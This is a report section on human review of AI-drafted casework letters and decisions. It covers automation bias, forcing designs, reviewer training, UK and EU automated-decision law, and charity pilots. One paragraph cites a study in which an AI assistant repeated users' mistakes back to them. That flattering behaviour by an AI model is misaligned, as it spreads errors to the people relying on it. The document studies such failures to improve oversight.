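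This is the best evidence so far that a change to the screen can help trained professionals who are checking a language model. It does not show which part of the nudge worked, because physicians saw both parts or neither. I would guess the traffic light caused most of the effect, since a general accuracy figure is much like the warnings Vicente and Matute tested.

The conditions also favoured the traffic light. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so there were many errors to detect, and one of the three rating models had written the recommendations. A model may spot an error a researcher planted in its text more easily than one it made itself.

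### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Buçinca and colleagues introduced the best-known way of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. They borrowed the term "cognitive forcing function" from medicine, where it means a device that interrupts quick judgement, such as a checklist or diagnostic time-out. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

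Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

| Right ingredient picked | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

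The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than they would have without the AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, probably because forcing also makes people reject good advice, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Forcing could still be worthwhile for a charity if the errors it prevents are missed deadlines.

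The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the study is not evidence that answering first works better than a simple delay. People also tended to like and trust the more effective designs less, and advisers can usually find a way round a step they dislike.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. They failed especially with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

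Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found a more basic limit. They paid 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated the probability that each of two answers was correct, saw GPT-4's answer, and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Participants knew that GPT-4 was usually, but not always, right.

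GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After about 16 hours of research each, the participants were right 74% of the time, no better than if they had accepted every answer. Their confidence in GPT-4's answers rose after the research, even when those answers were wrong. Many looked for a contradiction, found none, and took this as confirmation. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

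Everyone in this study gave an estimate first, so it cannot show whether doing so helped. It does show that committing to an answer gives little protection to someone who does not know the subject. A debt adviser who decides what a letter should say before opening the draft has good reason to defend that view, but a new volunteer who guesses at a benefit rule will probably abandon the guess when the draft differs.

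Answering first can also fail if the reviewer tells the tool their answer. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items in survival problems, alone and then with an AI assistant. The assistant tended to repeat people's mistakes back to them. Training in prompt writing reduced this but did not stop errors from spreading. An adviser who wants a second opinion should therefore ask "What is the deadline?" rather than "The deadline is 12 November, isn't it?"

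Most research on over-reliance has used multiple-choice decisions, as *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues instead asked 214 people to review AI drafts, such as a news summary and a set of council minutes, along with the plan the AI had followed. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

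Before giving feedback, participants answered questions about what each step of the plan assumed, considered what would happen if a key step changed, did both, or did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the work feel harder. Doing both may have been no better than doing neither, or even worse. But participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a charity should choose between such prompts by counting missed errors rather than by asking staff which they prefer.

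The letter to Martin Doyle told him to contact the DWP once he had his physiotherapist's letter. An adviser who asked what that sentence assumed would see that it assumes he has time to wait. For advice letters, nobody has tested either asking this question or listing the required points before opening the draft, but both apply the same idea to a task where the reviewer has good notes.

### Links from claims to sources

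People check more when checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, similarly reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. If Ms Keogh's adviser could click on a figure in her letter to see the matching line in the notes, the adviser would find within seconds that "£60 a month" has no matching line.

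A link is more useful than an explanation because it leads to something the model did not write. Explanations can help, but their effect depends on their form. In an experiment reported in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Step-by-step reasoning from the model improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

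Links can fail reviewers the way online research failed Recchia and colleagues' participants. A reviewer who opens three links and finds three accurate quotations becomes more confident in the whole letter, including the sentence with no link. A linked passage may also be genuine but irrelevant, because it comes from last year's guidance or applies to a different benefit. So the reviewer should ask whether the passage would convince someone of the claim if they had not seen the letter.

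Software could help reviewers spot omissions by linking each line of the notes to the part of the letter that covers it. Ordinary links from the letter to the notes cannot do this, because a missing sentence has no link. If the letter left out "Must send payslips by 14 March", the reviewer would see that line in the notes without a match. This design is untested, and it would fail if the software matched the line to a vague sentence such as "Please call me if anything changes".

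### Required checks on named facts

A charity can also require reviewers to confirm certain facts before they approve a letter, such as the client's name, deadlines, sums of money, and anything the client has to do. If the screen shows "Deadline: 24 March" beside a tick box, a busy adviser can tick it without opening the notes. Skipping the notes is much harder if the adviser has to type the deadline from them while the draft is hidden, and the software then compares that entry with the draft.

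This is a small version of answering first. Its advantage is that the adviser only needs to know where to find the answer. It would also have revealed the missing deadline in Mr Doyle's letter, because the adviser would have typed 2 November and found no matching date in the draft.

However, reviewers may check only the named facts and overlook something like Mr Doyle's falls. The extra step also leaves less time for the rest of the letter. At two minutes a letter, a charity that sends 400 letters a month would spend over 13 hours a month on it, so it should name only facts that could cause serious harm if wrong. These recommendations are judgements, which a charity could test by seeding errors in both listed and unlisted facts. If reviewers caught fewer errors in unlisted facts with the list than without it, that would show that the list was narrowing their attention.

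### A second model that flags problems

The traffic light in the physicians' trial was a check by other models, and its result is encouraging, but Recchia and colleagues found no benefit from a different kind of AI help. Half of their participants also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research into its answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without the questions. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Some participants worked through the questions, found that the results agreed with the AI, and did no further research.

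A flag tells the reviewer where to look, which is useful only if the model flags the right things. The larger danger is what happens to letters with no flag. Suppose a reviewer working without flags finds 60% of faulty letters. With flags, they find 80% of the faulty letters that the model has flagged but, having relaxed, only 20% of the rest. If the model flags a share s of the faulty letters, then

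Detection rate = 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s)

The detection rate is higher than 60% only if s is above two-thirds. A model that flags half of the faulty letters would reduce the rate to 50%, even though every correct flag helped. The 80% and 20% are guesses, but a charity can measure both by seeding some errors that its model flags and some that it misses.

False alarms are also a problem. If 5% of letters are faulty, and the model flags 80% of those and 10% of the sound ones, about seven in ten flags will be false. Reviewers will soon learn to dismiss them. Including the exact conflict in each flag, such as "letter says £60 a month; no such figure in the notes", should help because the reviewer can then check it quickly.

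A second model is also likely to miss some of the same errors as the first, especially if both read the same incomplete notes or learned the same outdated rule. Using a model from another company may reduce this overlap but will not help with something the client said that nobody recorded. Reviewers should probably do their own check before they see the second model's flags, then use the flags to catch what they missed.

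### What reviewer training consists of

Guidance for charities mostly tells staff to check AI output but doesn't teach them how. Bridgespan's instruction to treat every output as a draft is sensible, but it would not help a new adviser find the missing payslips. No charity or social care body seems to have published a test of whether its AI training makes reviewers catch more errors.

Government Communications recommends AI literacy training for all staff, in which they learn by doing and from each other, and separate briefings for leaders on the tools' limitations as well as their strengths. It also recommends that employers give staff time to attend. In one of its fictional examples, Sarah, a hiring manager whose employer made training optional, has to check an AI's scores for job applicants. She finds the scores plausible and changes none.

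The advice to practise is reasonable, but studies of training have mostly involved students and physicians. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared middle-school pupils who attended a short workshop with pupils who did not. The workshop group accepted vague prompts less often and asked the AI more follow-up questions, but their overall ability to tell vague prompts from precise ones was not clearly better. Training can make people more suspicious without improving their judgment, and a suspicious reviewer may make correct letters worse.

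Some newer courses combine teaching with practice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked with a chatbot in a custom web application. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes building resistance to AI errors by adapting "inoculation", which prepares people for misinformation by showing them weakened examples of it. The proposal is untested, and its pilot course had no control group.

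### A half-day course for reviewers

The course below takes three and a half hours and uses short letters, each with half a page of notes. Nobody has tested the whole course. The last column shows which parts have some experimental support.

| Minutes | Activity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Review six drafts, three with a seeded error, before any teaching | Tested as a way to measure detection |
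| 30 | Types of error, with real examples | Judgement; warnings alone had small and inconsistent effects |
| 30 | List the points from the notes, open the draft, compare, then trace each statement back | Answering first tested on simpler tasks; the list is judgement |
| 15 | Break | |
| 50 | Practise on eight drafts, half of them faulty, with the answer after each | Feedback tested on images and visual search, not on letters |
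| 25 | When to refuse or escalate | Judgement |
| 30 | Review six new drafts, three with a seeded error | Tested as a way to measure detection |

Training examples of errors should come from real work, and each should need a different kind of check. A reviewer can spot a garbled name by reading the draft, but could catch the false report of suicidal ideation that a social worker found in an AI summary only by comparing the summary with the conversation. The reply that offered dietary advice to a woman with nausea is an example of an accurate draft that gives advice too soon. To show biased wording, the trainer can put two summaries of the same needs side by side. The charity should add mistakes from its own tool, with clients' details removed.

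Practice with feedback is the part of training most likely to change behaviour. In the field experiment with blood cells, people missed fewer cancerous cells in their ordinary work when half of the practice images were cancerous and came with feedback. Half of the practice drafts should therefore be faulty, including at least two with something missing, so that reviewers do not practise only on wrong figures. The trainer should also count every correct statement that a reviewer changes for the worse, including in the sound drafts, and tell the reviewer about these changes along with the errors they missed.

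Feedback should show where the reviewer could have found the error. Telling a reviewer "You missed the payslips" is less useful than pointing to the line in the notes and asking whether they read it.

**Refusing and escalating.** Reviewers should practise refusing to approve drafts, since many will never have seen a colleague do it. They should refuse to approve a letter if they cannot see its source, or if it states a rule that they could not confirm without the tool. They should also stop when the draft's account of a risk to someone conflicts with their memory of the conversation. In each case they need a named person to ask, and should send that person the source and a specific question, because a general request such as "Can you check this?" invites a colleague to skim the letter and agree.

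Recchia and colleagues' study also suggests that reviewers should not treat a statement about benefits or debt law as confirmed just because they searched and found nothing against it. They should find a passage that supports it or pass it to a specialist. Managers should attend the training session too, because it will achieve little if they complain whenever a letter is late.

There is no good evidence on how often reviewers need refresher training. Twenty minutes every three months seems manageable, with an extra session when the supplier changes the model. The best material is the seeded errors that the charity's own reviewers have missed since the last session.

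Several charities could test the course together by choosing at random which reviewers take it first and giving the others the final six drafts while they wait. Showing that the course raises detection from 50% to 70% would take about 93 seeded drafts in each group, or 31 reviewers with three each. A single charity with six reviewers can still compare their results before and after the course. It should give half of them the two sets of drafts in the opposite order, in case one set is easier, and test everyone again three months later with drafts they have not seen.

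## What the law and the people affected expect of a reviewer

Planting known errors in drafts shows how many faults a reviewer finds. Data protection law has a different test, called meaningful human involvement, which is whether a person had real influence over a decision about someone. An adviser can pass this test despite missing half the errors in the drafts. If a more accurate colleague checks only one decision in five, the other four fail it.

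### The UK rules since February 2026

UK law treats a decision as solely automated when no person played a meaningful part in making it. This test is in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the main British data protection law. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with these articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The articles cover only significant decisions, meaning those that have a legal effect on a person or a similarly significant effect. Refusing someone a benefit or housing support has a legal effect. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a decision may be similarly significant if it affects someone's finances, housing, health or access to essential services.

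An organisation that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must tell the person about it and let them comment on it, ask for a human to intervene, and contest it. If the decision uses special category data, such as details of someone's health or ethnicity, the organisation also needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a basis in contract or law. Casework files contain a lot of health information, so this stricter rule will often apply to a charity that automates decisions.

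The Act contains no definition of "meaningful", although anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations on what counts in particular kinds of case. The most detailed official guide is the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, which expects a person who:

- assesses the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
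- is able to influence that outcome
- has the discretion and authority to change it
- has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- takes account of the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO expects a human to review every decision about a person before the organisation applies it, and wants a record of how the reviewer was involved. Checking a sample afterwards or monitoring a system that acts by itself is therefore not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as review either.

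None of these criteria concerns the share of errors the reviewer catches. The physicians who missed two-thirds of the faulty replies to patients had clinical training and could change any draft. If the replies had been decisions, most of the physicians' involvement would probably have counted as meaningful.

The ICO's criteria may still change. Its consultation has closed, and it plans to publish the final guidance in winter 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), a statutory code on AI and automated decisions should follow in 2027, and courts will have to take it into account.

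Organisations can easily believe they pass the test when they do not. Arnold & Porter reports that the ICO found many employers with automated recruitment tools were probably making solely automated decisions, and that several did not know or acknowledge it. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the human review that employers claimed to do was often inconsistent or superficial.

### How the EU differs

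Article 22 of the EU's GDPR prohibits significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The UK now allows most such decisions with safeguards. The ICO, quoted by Inside Privacy, calls this a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

A token check is not enough under either EU or British law, but EU law gives more weight to what happened before the person decided. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, describes a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. The court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 may therefore still apply even when a bank employee formally makes the final choice. British courts do not have to follow this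 ruling.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber EUR 824,990,000 for breaking the EU ban, after finding that its systems had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber has appealed. The ban may change, since Rijo notes that the European Commission has tried to alter the reading of Article 22 as a prohibition. EU member states agreed their position on wider data protection reforms in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the reforms are not yet law.

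### A refusal approved unread

Suppose a charity gives hardship grants to individuals. An AI tool scores each application and drafts a reply, and a grants officer approves 40 refusals in two minutes without opening any of them. The officer has the authority to change the refusals but assesses none, so the decisions are solely automated. They probably also have a significant effect on anyone who needed the money for rent or heating.

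The charity therefore owes these applicants the four safeguards, but has probably not provided them if it believes the officer reviewed the refusals. If the tool used information about applicants' health, the refusals may be unlawful altogether. Reading ten of the 40 would help only those ten people. The rules protect only individuals, so they would not apply if the charity rejected another charity's funding bid in the same way.

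### A person who decides from an AI summary

Suppose the officer reads an AI summary of each application and then decides. The closest example in the ICO's guidance is a human resources manager who reviews an automated record of an employee's late arrivals and decides to issue a warning, which the ICO counts as meaningful involvement. But a list of clocking-in times is close to the raw evidence, whereas a summary contains only a selection of it. If the summary leaves out an eviction notice, the officer decides without taking account of a fact that should have affected the decision.

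An officer who opens the application whenever the summary seems thin is probably legally safe in the UK, but one who never opens it and adopts the summary's phrase "low priority" comes much closer to approving refusals unread. The legal risk is greater in the EU if the officer draws strongly on a rating in the summary, although the SCHUFA case concerned a numerical score and it is unclear how far its reasoning extends to prose.

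Public bodies may also have a duty to find out enough before they decide. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the four safeguards no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the result. Huq finds a remedy in a 1976 case about grammar schools in Tameside. The education secretary had ordered the council to carry out an earlier plan to abolish selective schools because he doubted that the council could select pupils in time. Lord Diplock thought the secretary had not found out enough to judge whether the council was being unreasonable.

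Huq argues that, by the same reasoning, an authority that relies substantially on an AI recommendation must inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. This is an argument about how courts should apply the duty to inquire. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. A council that had measured what share of errors its reviewers catch could answer a legal challenge much better than one that had only a list of sign-offs.

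### A draft that someone rewrites

An officer who decides to refuse a grant and then has a tool draft the letter has made the decision personally, so the rules on automated decisions do not apply. This is true whether or not the officer rewrites the draft.

If an AI tool recommends a refusal and the officer rewrites every sentence the applicant will read to sound kinder, without asking whether the refusal is right, the log will show heavy editing but the decision will still be the tool's. A charity that wants evidence of meaningful involvement should record the officer's reasons for the outcome, because the number of edits is a poor measure of how carefully the officer considered the decision.

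Most casework letters fall outside these rules. Ms Keogh's letter, for example, contains several errors about her debts but no decision about her. It is harder to classify a chatbot's answer that wrongly says someone does not qualify for a benefit. The ICO uses "decision" broadly, to include a conclusion that is reached by analysing someone's information and that may influence what people do. An adviser who passes on the chatbot's answer without checking it might therefore be passing on an automated decision. This is only a possibility, because the ICO gives no such example and the benefits agency makes the official decision.

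### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which is separate from the GDPR, regulates the tools. Article 14 requires the companies that develop high-risk systems ("providers") to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems ("deployers") to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

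The Act's list of high-risk uses could cover a charity that uses AI to assess who qualifies for essential benefits or services on a public authority's behalf, to screen job applicants, or to grade students at a college it runs. The list probably would not cover a charity that uses AI to help asylum applicants write their statements, to draft advice letters, or to give grants from its own funds. British charities need to consider the Act only if they work in the EU or if people there use their tools' output.

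These duties do not apply yet because an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so the relevant date for most charities is December 2027.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the duty to make people aware of automation bias falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload and the training, which also affect the bias. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but they think it can plausibly be read as giving deployers a share of the duty.

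Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will only tell users that automation bias exists. Vicente and Matute's experiments with warnings suggest that this would achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, it should require measures that reduce the bias.

Enforcement would be difficult under either reading. A single wrong decision cannot prove automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake unaided. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could look at records such as time stamps. Forty approvals in two minutes would be strong evidence that nobody had read the files, but would not establish why.

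A provider can also decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it only supports a human assessment. Article 14 then does not apply, even though people may over-rely on such a system. A provider might try to claim this exemption for a tool that summarises files for benefits officers.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including people's tendency to reject good output. That seems sensible, although research on training reviewers is too limited for a standard based on it to prescribe much yet.

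### Responsibility without control

Someone who signs off a letter is responsible for it and must answer for its errors, but signing does not give them control, meaning the ability to prevent those errors. A supervisor who signs off Ms Keogh's letter without seeing the notes is responsible for the invented £60 but has no control over it.

Data protection law makes the organisation responsible, and Arnold & Porter note that buying a tool does not transfer that responsibility to the vendor. But within the organisation, a sign-off rule can shift the blame to an employee. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of British MPs and peers, found a similar problem between companies. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concludes that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm.

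The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even when that person had little control over the system. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on operators whose control panel had misled them about a stuck valve.

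Elish's case histories show that blame can fall this way, but not how often it does. There seem to be no figures on how employers treat staff who approve a faulty AI draft. Still, blame could fall this way in British social work, where it was not always clear who was responsible for an AI output.

When a reviewer misses a fault in a letter, the charity should therefore ask what the reviewer could have found with the papers and time they had. If a manager's targets did not allow the nine minutes it took to find the missing deadline in Mr Doyle's letter, the manager had more control over the error than the adviser who signed it.

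### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he concludes that people cannot do what most of these policies require, such as recognising an algorithm's mistakes and overriding only those. He argues that the policies end up legitimising flawed tools, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision.

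Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using any algorithm for the decision in question and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Green's claim about people's abilities is too strong if it means that review never works, since the hotline workers in Allegheny County compensated for many wrong scores. But it describes the Los Angeles caseworkers well, and the physicians with 20 hours of AI training fairly well. A policy that only requires "human review" does not ensure that reviewers have the independent information the hotline workers had.

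A charity can meet Green's burden of proof on a small scale. Before it introduces a drafting tool, it could give its advisers drafts with planted errors, including omissions, and decide in advance how many they must catch. If they miss most of the omissions, "an adviser checks every letter" is not yet a good reason to use the tool.

### The case for a named reviewer

Someone who accepts these objections may still want a named reviewer on every file, so that the client has someone who can explain a decision and put it right, and so that professional judgement stays in work that needs it.

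Naming a reviewer helps a client get redress only if the client knows the name, knows that something is wrong, and can get the outcome changed. A client who doesn't know that a letter left out a deadline has no reason to complain until the deadline has passed. The organisation usually provides compensation and corrections, and a working complaints procedure would secure them whether or not a named employee had signed.

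In the UK, genuine human involvement in a decision removes some of the applicant's rights. Under Article 22C, an applicant refused by a machine alone can insist on human intervention and contest the decision. These rights don't apply if an officer followed the machine's recommendation after a genuine review, though the applicant may still be able to complain, or go to court if a public authority made the decision. Losing the Article 22C safeguards is a reasonable exchange if the review is good, but the legal test does not measure how good it is.

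A reviewer's ability to use professional judgement depends on working conditions. A social worker who attended the visit has far more information to judge the note by than a supervisor who sees only the finished version. A name appears on the file in both cases, so it isn't evidence that anyone used their judgement.

Accountability may also make reviewers more careful, which is probably the best argument for naming them. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that participants in a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Those participants had reliable instruments to check, though. Accountability is unlikely to help a reviewer who has nothing to compare the draft with, and it may lead a defensive reviewer to change letters that were already correct.

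### What carers think of reviewed notes

It matters to people who rely on social care whether someone checks AI-written notes. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, recruited 1,127 carers in England for a survey experiment and analysed the answers of the 1,102 who passed an attention check. About half cared for someone who had been through a needs assessment, in which a council decides what support a person needs.

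All the carers read about Alex, who has a chronic illness and becomes tearful during an hour-long assessment at home. The researchers randomly varied how the social worker took notes. In the first version, the social worker typed them. In the second, an AI tool recorded the meeting and wrote a summary, which the social worker checked and corrected. In the third, the social worker used the AI summary without checking it against the recording. The carers then rated nine aspects of the process from 1 to 5.

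| Average rating | Human notes | Reviewed AI notes | Unreviewed AI notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Alex express themselves | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| Respected privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |
| Treated Alex as a person | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Aimed to understand Alex's situation fully | 3.87 | 3.69 | 2.95 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
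| Collected only the minimum information | 3.54 | 3.28 | 3.33 |
| Was transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| Was impartial | 3.94 | 3.79 | 3.21 |

Reviewed AI notes scored about as well as human notes on six of the nine measures, with no statistically significant difference. They scored worse on privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting only the minimum information. Unreviewed AI notes scored significantly below both reviewed AI notes and human notes on every measure except minimum information. The sample came from an online panel and does not represent all carers, but the differences are large enough that the preference for review is probably real.

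These ratings don't show that review catches errors. The carers saw no notes, so they could not judge whether the social worker had missed anything. They had only the scenario's statement that the social worker had made corrections "where necessary". A real social worker who skimmed the summary for two minutes could give a client the same assurance.

Carers who read about the check also gave higher ratings for privacy and for how well the process let Alex express themselves. The check could not have affected either, because both AI versions described the same meeting and the same recording, and the check came afterwards. Reading that a person had reviewed the notes seems to have improved carers' impression of the whole process. This supports Green's concern that human oversight can make a tool acceptable whether or not the oversight works, although the experiment did not test a flawed tool.

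In their written comments, even the most enthusiastic carers wanted a person to stay involved. Meers and colleagues also describe "cautious adopters", who supported the tools under certain conditions. Many of them wanted the person being assessed to receive the summary and have a chance to correct it. That person might notice that the summary left out a fall the social worker had forgotten, and would have a strong reason to check. None of the three versions of the scenario included this step.

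## Sign-off in charities

The carers who preferred reviewed notes knew only that a social worker had checked them, and a charity's clients usually know just as little about the review. Sign-off, the recorded approval of an output by a named person, protects clients only if that person could have found the errors. Two British advice organisations have published results from their own tools. A supervisor approved each answer at Citizens Advice, and advisers at Money Advice Trust checked letters about their own calls.

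### Caddy at Citizens Advice

Citizens Advice consists of a national charity and about 250 independent local ones in England and Wales. The local charity for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford built the first version of Caddy, and the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence helped develop it.

A Citizens Advice adviser helping a client types a question to Caddy, an AI tool, in the office's chat software. Caddy searches trusted sources, mainly GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and a language model uses the relevant passages to draft an answer with links. The draft goes first to a supervisor, who can add corrections or extra context before approving or rejecting it, according to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, which describes a March 2025 talk by Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice. If the supervisor approves the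 draft, the adviser receives it with any additions and explains the answer to the client. The tool's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*, says that if the supervisor rejects the draft, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments.

A trainee therefore never sees a wrong answer that the supervisor has rejected, whereas the Los Angeles caseworkers saw every wrong suggestion and often adopted it. But Caddy's supervisor still reads the AI's answer before forming a view, and knows the client only through the adviser's question. If the adviser asks whether a client can claim Universal Credit but forgets to mention that the client is a student, the supervisor may approve an answer that is right for most people but wrong for this client.

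Citizens Advice tried Caddy, a customer service AI assistant, in six local offices for four to six weeks. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's page *Caddy* reports that in a randomised trial, 80% of the assistant's answers were good enough to pass to advisers without revision. An answer took about four minutes, including the supervisor's check, and advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to say they were confident giving advice. The results come from more than 1,000 calls, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*.

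These figures don't measure how accurate the answers were or what share of the wrong ones supervisors caught. Stanford Law School treats 80% approval as 80% accuracy, but supervisors may have approved some wrong answers and revised others that were right but unclear. An answer took four minutes, down from ten, but supervisors had only part of those four minutes. That may be enough time to confirm a familiar rule but not to read three pages of guidance.

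The confidence figure describes how advisers felt. DSIT gives it only as a ratio, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%. DSIT also states that advisers with Caddy were 1.5 times more likely to resolve clients' issues, whereas UKAuthority reports that they were more likely to say they could resolve them. An adviser who wrongly tells a client that they have nothing to claim may well consider the issue resolved. To get the missing figures, Citizens Advice could have a specialist re-check a sample of approved answers and plant errors in the supervisors' queue.

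The supervisors soon became a bottleneck. Some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and the team was exploring this for experienced staff. The team also hoped to build a bank of vetted answers that advisers, and perhaps eventually a public chatbot, could use without review. In *Building Caddy*, a question-and-answer page from the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations (SCVO), Pearson called the supervisor's role a "crucial safeguard". He explained that it also keeps Caddy within the accreditation rules for immigration advice, because a person in the accredited organisation validates each answer.

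Letting advisers approve Caddy's answers themselves would remove much of what makes its design safe. Advisers mostly ask Caddy about things they don't know, which makes them poor judges of its answers. A bank of vetted answers is more promising, but benefit rules and rates change, so each answer would need an expiry date. Each would also need a list of the client circumstances it depends on, or an adviser could give a student an answer vetted for someone in work.

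It is unclear how widely Citizens Advice uses Caddy now. The charity planned a national rollout for 2025, according to SCVO, and the Incubator planned pilots in government departments. The DSIT page, archived in July 2026, still mentions only six offices and plans for expansion, but the department may not have updated it. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Caddy (Gov.UK)*, a directory entry from the same month, lists the tool as active.

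### Money Advice Trust's letters

Money Advice Trust runs National Debtline, a free debt advice service. After a call, it sends the client a Confirmation of Advice letter. The letter is mostly standard text and can be long, technical and hard to act on. The charity used a grant from the Money and Pensions Service, a public body that funds debt advice, to test a tool that drafts a personalised letter from the call transcript, the client's record and the adviser's notes.

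Clients act on these letters. Money Advice Trust's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2026) records that 90% of 2,842 National Debtline clients surveyed six months after getting advice had followed some or all of the steps. People also tend to believe an advice charity over a chatbot. In a national poll for AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026), 47% said they would follow a free advice service if an AI tool contradicted it, and only 12% said they would follow the tool. An AI's mistake may therefore do more harm in a charity's letter than in a reply from ChatGPT.

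Joseph (2026) reports in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* that two pilots produced more than 500 letters. Over 45% were ready to send unchanged, and another 47% needed at most two or three minutes of editing. The full report, Money Advice Trust's *MaPS Transformation Grant* (2026), also gives the faults that advisers found. Twenty advisers took part in each pilot and judged each letter against the advice they had given.

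| Fault reported by the adviser | First pilot (191 letters) | Second pilot (370 letters) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not report the advice correctly | 27.2% | 18.9% |
| Left out something it should contain | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Contained something it should not | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Inaccurate or confusing language | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| None of these | 34.6% | 46.2% |

Advisers also rated letters green if they could go out as they were, amber if they needed a quick edit, and red if a quick edit would not be enough. The report does not state which pilot these ratings come from, but the percentages fit the second pilot's 370 letters, which would make 178 green, 165 amber and 27 red. The advisers found that about 70 of those 370 letters misreported their advice. If the ratings are from the second pilot, at least 43 of the letters that misreported the advice were rated green or amber. Amber may be a fair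 rating for a letter with one wrong figure, but anyone who reads only the headline results would not guess that almost one letter in five misreported the advice. Advisers also noted faults in at least seven of the green letters.

These are only the faults that advisers noticed. The report describes no second check of their answers and no planted errors. Omissions are easy to miss, which may be one reason they are the least common fault in the table. The pilots also did not compare the AI's letters with the existing ones, which may have faults too.

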